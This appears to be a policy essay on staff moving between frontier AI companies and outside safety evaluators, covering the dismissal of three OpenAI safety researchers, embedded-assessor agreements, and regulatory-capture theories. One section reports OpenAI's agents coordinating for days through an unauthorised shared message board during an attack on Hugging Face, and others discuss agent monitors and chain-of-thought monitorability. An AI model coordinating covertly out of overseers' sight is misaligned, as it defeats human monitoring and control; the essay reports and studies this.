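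For the next few years, though, the number of trainees and the share who join outside bodies affect the number of new senior people more than retention does. An outside body that needs 20 more team leaders by 2031 should work on recruitment as well as retention.

The true loss rate could be well above or below 15%. The founders of Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab had typically stayed at OpenAI for two to four years, which would imply losses of 25% to 50% a year if staff left outside bodies as quickly. But only 8% of the academics whom Jurowetzki and colleagues followed moved to industry at any point in the careers they observed, which suggests that people who like public research can be very loyal to it. This model also doesn't count moves between outside bodies, such as from UK AISI to METR, as losses.

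A pool of 270 people is about twice the combined technical staff of UK AISI and METR in November 2026, including junior staff. Those two bodies could fill every senior post from it and leave plenty of people for others. But 270 would be barely enough if governments began to license large training runs, or if laws required regular independent evaluations of every frontier model.

The wait is a more serious problem. Under these assumptions, someone who finished a fellowship in 2026 would become senior in 2031. Earlier graduates, of whom MATS had 446 by January 2026, will become senior sooner. But the outside bodies can't produce a large group of experienced people within a year or two, however much they spend on training. If they need one that quickly, they will have to hire people who are already senior, many of whom work at the frontier companies.

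## What happens when staff of outside bodies go to work inside the companies?

Return traffic is the movement of people from outside bodies or government into frontier companies, whether or not they had worked at one before. The companies hire researchers who have studied or tested frontier models, and officials who know how governments make decisions. An outside body can spend five years training a recruit to become a senior researcher and then lose that person to a company within weeks. Embedded assessors also work inside the companies, but an outside body still employs them.

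Tomek Korbak worked at UK AISI before moving to OpenAI, where he became the technical contact for a visiting team of investigators from METR and Redwood Research. About five weeks after the team published its report, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues who had also come from outside bodies.

### Researchers and officials the companies hired

The two colleagues were Jasmine Wang, formerly of UK AISI, and Mikita Balesni, formerly of Apollo Research. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper about keeping models' written reasoning open to inspection, lists all three under their earlier employers. If those affiliations were current at publication, none of the three had been at OpenAI for more than about 15 months when it dismissed them.

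UK AISI is large enough to absorb the loss of two researchers. But Korbak had led a 2025 sketch of a safety case for AI control, and his co-author Geoffrey Irving has since given up his full-time post at the institute. Three people who became well known because they lost their jobs can't show how often researchers make this move or how it usually ends.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, is the best-known official to have joined a frontier company. She left the institute in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. Her team, Beneficial Deployments, tries to get Anthropic's models used in fields such as health and education, and she did not join to lobby. About three months before she left, the institute had published a joint test of an Anthropic model. Nothing public suggests that the test and her move were connected, and a new administration had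 just taken office, which is an ordinary reason for a director to leave. Moves like hers still worry people because an official may turn out to have evaluated a future employer.

Other officials took jobs that deal directly with policy. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, became head of national security policy at Anthropic. Sasha Baker, a senior Pentagon official in the same administration, took the equivalent job at OpenAI. Anthropic has since recruited from the other party too, appointing Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in President Trump's first White House, to its board in February 2026, although a board seat is not a staff job.

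Rishi Sunak, who set up UK AISI as prime minister, became a part-time adviser to Anthropic in October 2025. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs at the time told him not to lobby the government until July 2026, two years after he left office.

Officials like these bring the companies little technical skill, but they know which department decides a question, what worries a minister, and how hard an institute without legal powers can push.

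### Six days in OpenAI's offices

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents coordinated for several days through an unauthorised shared message board. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate from its offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, took part as a METR contractor. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's agent monitor that summer, in a separate exercise.

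OpenAI at first gave the investigators only two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The three investigators had at most 18 working days between them to study agent activity from 26 June to 13 July. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

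With so little time, investigators depend heavily on someone inside the company who knows where the records are and what they mean. Korbak came from an institute that tests models, so he presumably understood what the investigators needed better than most of his colleagues.

The report came out on 26 August. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions. By that measure, the visit went well. But the visit also depended on OpenAI's willingness to extend it, because the investigators had no standing right to return.

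On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators much more access. He promised them "employee-like access" to its internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni around 1 October. According to Free Press Journal, which relayed The Wall Street Journal's first report, Korbak had worked on OpenAI's safety team and the other two on alignment. The newspaper's unnamed sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*,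 the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside body.

The three replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety committees, and each also posted a personal account.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him which statements were the problem or when he had made them, and he received nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in the post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning, over several months, that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

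Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with people at other companies on a shared commitment to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, so talking to outsiders was a large part of his job. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, had support from board members and executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

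Wang's explanation concerned an executive's email inbox, not an evaluator. OpenAI told her she had lost her job for accessing the inbox, according to Financial Express. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT didn't act, and her phone showed the executive's messages among her own. She opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive at once, and asked IT again to remove her access.

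The letter also denied that any of the three had been the source for an article in The Information about OpenAI designing models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. It said that policy on the Hugging Face investigation was being written while the investigation was under way, and that Korbak believed he was following the company's rules and norms as he tried to build trust with the evaluators. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* lists three requests that the researchers made of OpenAI:

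- It should embed outside safety auditors as it had promised, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to drop them.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models.
- It should let its safety researchers talk openly with those outside.

### OpenAI's reply, and what it left out

OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had also uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never fired anyone for doing so, and that it would stay "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They also praised the researchers' work and willingness to challenge ideas.

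The research leaders mostly agreed with the three requests. They said that contracts with outside assessors were nearly final and that many OpenAI researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. They also agreed that keeping models open to monitoring would require a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

They said little more about the reasons for the dismissals, explaining that they usually keep employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would resolve anything. The Associated Press (2026) noted that the company gave no more specific explanation. OpenAI has not publicly said what information was involved, which organisation received it, what the further breach of trust was, whether all three people took part in that breach, or whether the company told them about it. Balesni invited the company to write to them with specific concerns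 and predicted that it wouldn't.

The two sides agree that Korbak and Balesni talked extensively to outsiders and that Wang opened an email she should not have seen, but they dispute whether any of this broke a rule. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the letter says some were still being written. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the relevant policies with their dates, without revealing anything about the individuals. If the rules on talking to METR came after Korbak's conversations, his account would be much stronger.

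The undisclosed breach of trust is harder to assess. If it happened and was serious, the letter leaves out the main reason for the dismissals. Companies often have good legal reasons to stay quiet about former staff, but a company with a weak case also benefits from silence. The researchers have an interest in describing their own conduct favorably. The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI retaliated against them.

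OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on its team for controlling very capable AI, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. This is his account, and two cases more than two years apart don't prove a policy, but they suggest that OpenAI employees take a career risk when they share work with outside researchers.

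The letter claimed that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Few current employees can confirm this in public, since those who are afraid are the least likely to say so. Thezvi observed at the time that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals, which could reflect fear or ordinary discretion. But the dismissals could frighten people even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. An employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR, and does not know which conversations, may reasonably decide to talk to METR less.

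### What the companies promised outside assessors

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to put its pledge into practice. On 15 October it announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these publicly without revealing what was removed.

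These terms came out of a negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had published its own proposal, which called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions and limits on access.

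In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not own shares in the company they are evaluating. The second condition could exclude a well-qualified person who recently left Anthropic and still holds its shares. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, although banks don't choose their inspectors as Anthropic chose METR.

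METR first tested the arrangement with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

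OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are nonprofits or evaluators already discussed. The fourth, Goodfire, is a company that sells tools for studying the inner workings of models. The table covers the terms that the companies and assessors had made public by the start of December 2026.

| Assessor and company | Staff and period | Subject | Limits on publication |
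|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not stated | Biological and chemical chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, no start date given | Whether models subvert their safeguards | Redactions; employees' remarks need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
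| Transluce at OpenAI | Team size not stated; six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Not stated |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Model internals during training | Not stated; mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on more limited terms, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

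Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually plain about what Transluce agreed to, and says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and desks. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety work and was one of the bodies the dismissed researchers wrote to. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment early in 2027.

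Apollo's team can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If any other OpenAI employee approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

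OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no common standard yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to other employees and seek formal statements about what they had learned informally. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also has protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says assessors get source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models where an assessment needs them. That is more than evaluators usually see. Apollo's six people will also have roughly 500 working days inside OpenAI, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigators.

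The programme still falls short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI linked it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to independent assessments, and did not mention Altman's broader pledge. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A six-day visit to investigate one incident arguably came closer to checking this.

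### What the outside bodies lose and gain

Outside bodies lose senior staff to the companies, and senior staff are the hardest for them to replace. Embedding staff in a company also leaves fewer people for work that needs no company's permission, even though nobody resigns. If the six people at Anthropic are all among METR's 25 named technical staff, that placement alone occupies about a quarter of the team, before METR sends anyone to OpenAI. This is still better for METR than losing them to the company, because METR keeps what they learn, as far as confidentiality terms allow.

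Embedded assessors will also meet the people who could hire them. Six months of working beside Anthropic's researchers could serve as a long interview for a job that comes with shares. An assessor who hopes for such an offer has a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody mentions a job. A company can also try to buy an assessor's whole organisation. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The deal would have made all of Goodfire's researchers OpenAI employees at once.

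Outside bodies that lose staff to the companies may gain allies there. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised them much more. He asked colleagues why, and he said nobody had a good answer. A researcher who had spent years at Apollo would recognise weak terms quickly, and a manager might listen more readily to a colleague than to an outside evaluator.

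The allies also help the company. An observer quoted by thezvi credited the three with central roles in the Hugging Face investigation, a petition to slow the frontier, and the push for a common monitoring standard. The observer also said they had defended OpenAI against outside criticism they thought was unfair. Outside bodies may give such a defence more weight because it comes from a former colleague. That helps when the criticism is wrong, but it could also make an evaluator too ready to accept the company's explanation.

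The protection these allies offer depends on their managers. Korbak could explain OpenAI's systems to METR only while he worked at OpenAI. When he left, METR kept whatever rights its agreements gave it but lost someone who knew both organisations. OpenAI's new contracts replace some of that informal contact with approved lists and official statements. These should last after any one person leaves, but they also let the company decide who speaks. Anthropic's terms allow more ordinary conversation, though nobody outside the company knows how its managers would treat an employee whose candour led to an embarrassing report.

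Korbak and Balesni both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to work less with METR. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI announced the new agreement, which lets METR set its own priorities within the chosen training run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed, and a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had not yet been agreed.

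## Do shared careers shape the safety norms that outside bodies propose?

The capability threshold policies that METR's staff helped propose commit a company to holding back if its own tests go badly enough. They don't make it pay for damage, apply for a licence or deal with harms that AI already causes. One possible reason is that several of the people who designed these policies used to work at frontier companies. *Both eyes open* (2023) describes the general worry that people qualified to work for an AI regulator often come from the industry's own networks, so the regulator and the industry can end up sharing a self-serving view of the risks.

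The drafting history gives some support to the worry that shared careers shape the safety norms outside bodies propose. But former employees of frontier AI companies have also asked for some of the toughest rules proposed, and academics who never worked at one have written rules much like METR's.

### Two theories of influence through ideas

Governments sometimes agree on technical problems, such as damage to the ozone layer, before they know what their own interests are. In his *Introduction* to a special journal issue, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) attributed much of this agreement to "epistemic communities". An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

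Officials usually turn to such a network after a shock, when they can't tell which policy would serve them. Its members explain the problem, and their explanation makes some options look sensible and others unworkable. Some members then take government posts, which helps their ideas outlast the crisis.

Haas distinguished these experts from lobbyists. In the politics of whaling, whale scientists, industry managers and environmental campaigners all tried to influence the rules, but Haas expected only the scientists to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about cause and effect. He also thought that experts' shared beliefs would outweigh the temptation to further their own careers or give superiors the advice they wanted.

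Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research on these communities had looked only at groups of scientists, usually one case at a time. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied the concept to AI researchers, using five conditions Cross had identified for influence. An epistemic community is more influential when the issue is uncertain and prominent. It also helps if the experts have access to decision-makers, get involved early or at a technical stage, and are more credible and united than their rivals. Finally, their aims should fit existing institutions and rest on respected data. The 2020 paper found that AI researchers already had access to senior people in companies and governments. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the issue was clearly uncertain and prominent too.

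James Kwak, a law professor, was interested in a less flattering kind of influence. American regulators often took the banks' side before the 2008 crash, and many of them seem to have sincerely believed that freer markets were good for the public. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argued that people adopt beliefs like this partly for reasons unrelated to evidence or money. He described three:

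- **Identity.** People trust members of their own group more. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees, even though the platoons were random.
- **Status.** People defer to those they look up to, sometimes for silly reasons. In one experiment, players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were effectively random.
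- **Relationships.** People care what their regular contacts think. A supermarket cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues who could see her working, but not if their shifts rarely overlapped.

Kwak expected these influences to matter most when an issue is complex and the public body has little capacity to study it, which makes AI safety an obvious candidate. A Transformer reporter wrote in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier company. The article is critical of the field even though Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of it.

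Both theories allow for sincere experts who know each other and advise governments on matters that few outsiders understand. The theories differ on what those experts will do when their beliefs conflict with the companies' interests.

| Possible demand | An epistemic community worried about catastrophe | Experts under cultural capture |
|---|---|---|
| Action on present harms, such as biased hiring software | Would probably leave it out, because it falls outside the shared project | Would leave it out or play it down |
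| A halt to frontier development | Would ask for it if members thought the danger justified it | Would avoid it |
| Liability and licences | Would ask for them if members thought they made catastrophe less likely | Would avoid them, unless they helped the leading companies |

We therefore can't tell which theory is right from silence about present harms, but we might be able to from silence about a halt. Haas's theory also implies that members will keep proposing the same safeguards when they change employers. Kwak's implies that people who have never worked at a company could still lean towards its views if their friends and mentors work there.

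Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the difficulty was telling it apart from ordinary ideology, in which officials act on their own view of the world. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, accepted his critics' point that regulatory decisions always have more than enough possible causes. Haas recommends a laborious method that is useful here, which is to identify a group's members, establish what they believed, trace what they did, look for the options they closed off, and then test other explanations.

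### Who drafted the three norms?

Anthropic published the first capability threshold policy in September 2023. It credited ARC Evals, the evaluation project that later became METR, with originating the broader framework, and thanked it for help with the parts about AI systems acting autonomously. ARC Evals published its own explanation of the idea a week later. Beth Barnes, who ran ARC Evals, and Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organisation and publicly argued for the policies, had both worked at OpenAI, as had Anthropic's founders. So an evaluator run by former OpenAI staff designed the norm with help from a company whose founders some of them already knew.

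Not all the advocates fit this description. Holden Karnofsky, one of the most prominent, had made his career in philanthropy, though he had also sat on OpenAI's board. When he argued for such policies in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. He later joined Anthropic himself. A count of company alumni in 2023 would not have included him, although he had closer ties to Anthropic than most of them did.

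**The Seoul commitments.** The British government took up the idea in October 2023, about six weeks after Anthropic's announcement, when it published a guide to safety practices for AI companies that listed "responsible capability scaling" first. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework of this kind. They agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

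The British and Korean governments announced the commitments without naming the drafters. Geoffrey Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that he advised on the wording in his first few days at UK AISI. His role was modest, and the government's guide contained the central idea before he arrived. Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, held a senior post at the institute throughout this period, but there is no public record of what she contributed to the text.

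The signatories must also have had a lot of influence, since a company can refuse to sign a promise it dislikes. The Seoul commitments are therefore better evidence of what 16 companies would accept in 2024 than of what Irving or his colleagues wanted.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper with about 40 authors, proposed keeping models' written reasoning readable. Tomek Korbak, then at UK AISI, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research, led the work. The other authors included Barnes of METR, Irving of UK AISI, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and Joe Benton, then at Anthropic. Senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed.

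Of the three norms, this one looks most like the work of an epistemic community. People from rival companies, a government institute and several nonprofits signed the same technical proposal. Korbak, Balesni and a third author, Jasmine Wang, then moved to OpenAI and kept pressing for it until the company dismissed them. Benton moved in the opposite direction. They seem to have kept their beliefs when they changed employers, as Haas would expect.

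### What do people with fewer company ties propose?

The AI Now Institute is a New York policy organisation that studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies that sell it. In August 2023, a month before Anthropic's policy appeared, it published *Zero Trust AI Governance* with two other nonprofits. The three groups wanted governments to start by enforcing existing laws, and to ban some uses of AI, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. They also wanted companies to have to prove that their systems were not harmful before releasing them, much as drug companies do, and to be legally liable for what their chatbots produce.

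MIRI, a nonprofit that has worried about AI catastrophe for about 25 years, wants an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. Governments would enforce it by monitoring the specialised chips needed to train large models. MIRI doesn't think a company's own tests could make it safe to continue development.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, came from panels led mainly by academics. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the groups working on safety. Like a capability threshold policy, the code calls for companies to define levels of risk, test their models against them, and hold a model back if the risk is unacceptable. But it also calls for independent outside evaluation in most cases and for reports of serious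 incidents, and it helps companies show that they comply with a law that carries fines. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused.

| Proposal | Drafters' ties to frontier companies | Liability | Licences | Halt to development | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold policies, 2023 | Strong | No | No | If the company's own tests require it | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Some; most drafters unnamed | No | No | If risks exceed the company's own limits | Brief mention |
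| Chain of Thought Monitorability, 2025 | Strong | No | No | No | No |
| EU code, 2025 | Few among the chairs | No, but the law allows fines | No | If risks are unacceptable | Partly |
| AI Now and partners, 2023 | Few | Yes | Proof of safety before release | Bans on some uses | Yes, the main subject |
| MIRI | Few | No | No | Yes | No |

The table initially appears to support the critics. None of the three norms with the most company involvement would be very burdensome for a company to follow, and the two most demanding proposals come from people with few ties to the companies.

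The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because AI Now was writing for legislators and could ask for laws. Neither a company policy nor a research paper can create a licensing system or make a company liable in court. A better test is what the same people proposed when they too were writing for governments.

Their record on licences is quite different from what the table suggests. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by researchers from companies, universities and think tanks, discussed requiring a licence to deploy the most capable models, and possibly to train them. Leung, then still at OpenAI, was a co-author. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency two months earlier. People with strong company ties were therefore proposing licences before the first capability threshold policy existed.

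Gillian Hadfield, an academic, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that governments license private regulators. A government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as an acceptably low rate of accidents, and audit the regulators' results. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will produce better methods of oversight than a government could develop by itself.

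Clark was at OpenAI when they released a first version in December 2019, so this idea too has survived a change of employer. It also has an obvious appeal for companies, which would get to choose their own regulators. Kwak warns about this in his chapter, describing how the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American bank regulator that depended on fees from the banks it supervised, seems to have tried to attract banks by promising lax regulation. *Both eyes open* argues that a market with many private regulators would be harder to capture than a single public one, but acknowledges that it did not model capture.

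Christiano's record on a pause is the most revealing. In an October 2023 essay about capability threshold policies, he wrote that even very good ones would leave a large risk, and that a long, global and properly enforced pause would reduce it much further if the world were united in wanting to minimise the danger. He supported the milder policy on the political judgement that it was achievable and could lead to regulation. That is hard to reconcile with cultural capture, since he had not come to think that what suited the companies was best for the public.

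METR, Apollo and Redwood have given little attention to liability or present harms, whoever the intended reader is.

People with few company ties have their own interests and blind spots, so an academic who wants strict rules for AI is not necessarily more objective than an engineer who wants loose ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, points out that AI threatens the livelihoods of lawyers, media companies, doctors and universities, among others. All of them would have reason to lobby such a regulator.

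### An older community

The people who proposed these norms may think alike because they belonged to the same intellectual community before they worked at frontier companies. If so, the companies hired from that community, and shared beliefs led to shared careers.

The AI safety community is older than the frontier AI companies. OpenAI, for example, was founded in 2015. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* dates the fear of machines escaping human control to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Transformer traces the modern field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing in 2003 about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Many of today's leading researchers say that Yudkowsky's writing led them into the field.

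In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues traced the AI safety community's central ideas to effective altruism and to earlier work on existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. The ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, none of which requires a job at a frontier company. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their work to raise worries that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group has an outsized influence on policy. It suggests requiring researchers to publish their evidence and methods so that outsiders can challenge them.

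Some of the people behind the 2023 policies also knew each other before they shared an employer. Christiano and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, when Amodei was at Google Brain and Christiano was a student at Berkeley. They later worked at OpenAI at the same time.

This explanation accounts well for what the norms cover. People who joined the field because they feared catastrophe will write rules about catastrophe, whoever employs them. The best evidence is MIRI, which belongs to the same community and has few company ties, but says just as little about present harms such as biased hiring software. The companies are therefore probably not the cause of this silence.

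It can't explain why the norms are so mild, though, and MIRI is also the best evidence of this. MIRI and METR share a fear and many intellectual influences, but MIRI wants to halt development and METR has helped to design conditions for continuing it. Haas's theory can accommodate a disagreement of this size. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who promoted nuclear arms control were several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals. But if members of the same community can support either a ban or a testing regime, the community's beliefs alone can't predict which one a member will choose.

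### What the companies will accept

Outside bodies may propose mild norms because companies have to agree to them. UK AISI has no power to compel companies, and METR depends on them for access. An adviser in this position will tend to propose norms that companies might accept, whatever her previous job.

The three norms fit this explanation well. Anthropic adopted its policy voluntarily, the Seoul text needed signatures, and the 2025 paper depended on the goodwill of the companies whose models it discussed. Christiano more or less gave this as his reasoning. The EU code, which had a law behind it, went further.

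Accepting a compromise is different from cultural capture. A negotiator who settles for half of what she wants can ask for the rest later, when she has more power, whereas an official under cultural capture no longer wants the rest. METR's advertised aims and Benton's demands for independent assessment suggest that people at METR still want more than they have got.

The difference could shrink over time. Someone who spends five years asking only for what Anthropic and OpenAI will accept may stop thinking about other proposals, and the people she hires may never have thought about them. Irving came to think that DeepMind had similarly narrowed his view of which research mattered. He recognized this after he had left, and people who stay may be less likely to notice it in themselves.

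For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how companies influence American AI policy. The experts mentioned agenda-setting (15 of 17) and advocacy (13) more often than "academic capture" (10) or cultural capture through status (7). These counts reflect opinions rather than measured influence, and the experts may have found lobbying easier to notice than deference. Still, they suggest that anyone worried about weak rules should look at the companies' direct efforts to influence policy before looking at their former employees.

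### Good ideas that many people would reach

The norms may have spread because they are sensible. Many dangerous industries run a test and then make a decision, and Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. If people with no connection to the companies reached the same answer independently, the drafters' careers would matter much less.

The EU code's chairs were academics and its safety chapter resembles METR's idea, but its drafters were not independent of the people they agreed with. Bengio advises UK AISI and co-wrote the 2025 monitorability paper. One of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had been the British government's only frontier AI researcher in 2023. Another, Markus Anderljung, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI and was the lead author of the licensing paper that Leung worked on. The drafters also had the Seoul commitments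 to work from. The code shows that academics were willing to adopt the idea, which is some evidence in its favour, but it doesn't show that they reached it independently.

Closeness to the companies could also help people have good ideas. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian research institute, von Knebel suggests that only people near the frontier of development may be able to foresee new risks. He also warns that the public loses control if private companies decide what counts as knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists the features that make AI especially prone to capture: rapid change, concentrated resources, and companies that know far more than their regulators. That gap in knowledge is also the reason for hiring company alumni. Barnes's testing work at OpenAI probably made ARC Evals better at deciding what a company should test for, but it's hard to see how anyone could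 separate that benefit from whatever outlook came with it.

Of the three explanations, the older community best explains what the norms are about, and the need for companies' consent best explains why they are mild. Independent discovery has the least evidence. Shared careers also mattered, because they helped the drafters meet, trust each other and know what a company could do. They probably made the norms arrive sooner and work better in practice, but there is much less reason to think they made the norms weaker.

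### Former employees who want stricter rules

Many former employees of frontier AI companies are among their harshest critics, including Benton and Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused OpenAI's non-disparagement terms. This is evidence against the view that working at a frontier company makes people sympathetic to it.

Liability is the most obvious omission from the three norms. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and undergo outside audits, and it would have let the state sue developers whose violations led to serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter supporting it, including some who still worked for companies lobbying against it.

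Anthropic asked for changes to the bill that would reduce enforcement before any harm occurred and rely more on liability afterwards. It came to think that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Kwak's theory can explain some of this. His mechanism depends on which group a person identifies with, and someone who resigns in protest has usually stopped identifying with the company. He also contrasts bank regulators with staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment and therefore resist the industries they regulate. Most people who leave a frontier company for METR or UK AISI resemble the EPA staff. They have given up money because they think the mission is important, and they would be embarrassed to be known as the companies' friends.

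Alumni who sign open letters may be no more typical than those who resign in public. An evaluator that needs a company's cooperation might also avoid hiring its loudest critics. Even if alumni as a whole hold strict views, those with access to the models could then hold milder ones.

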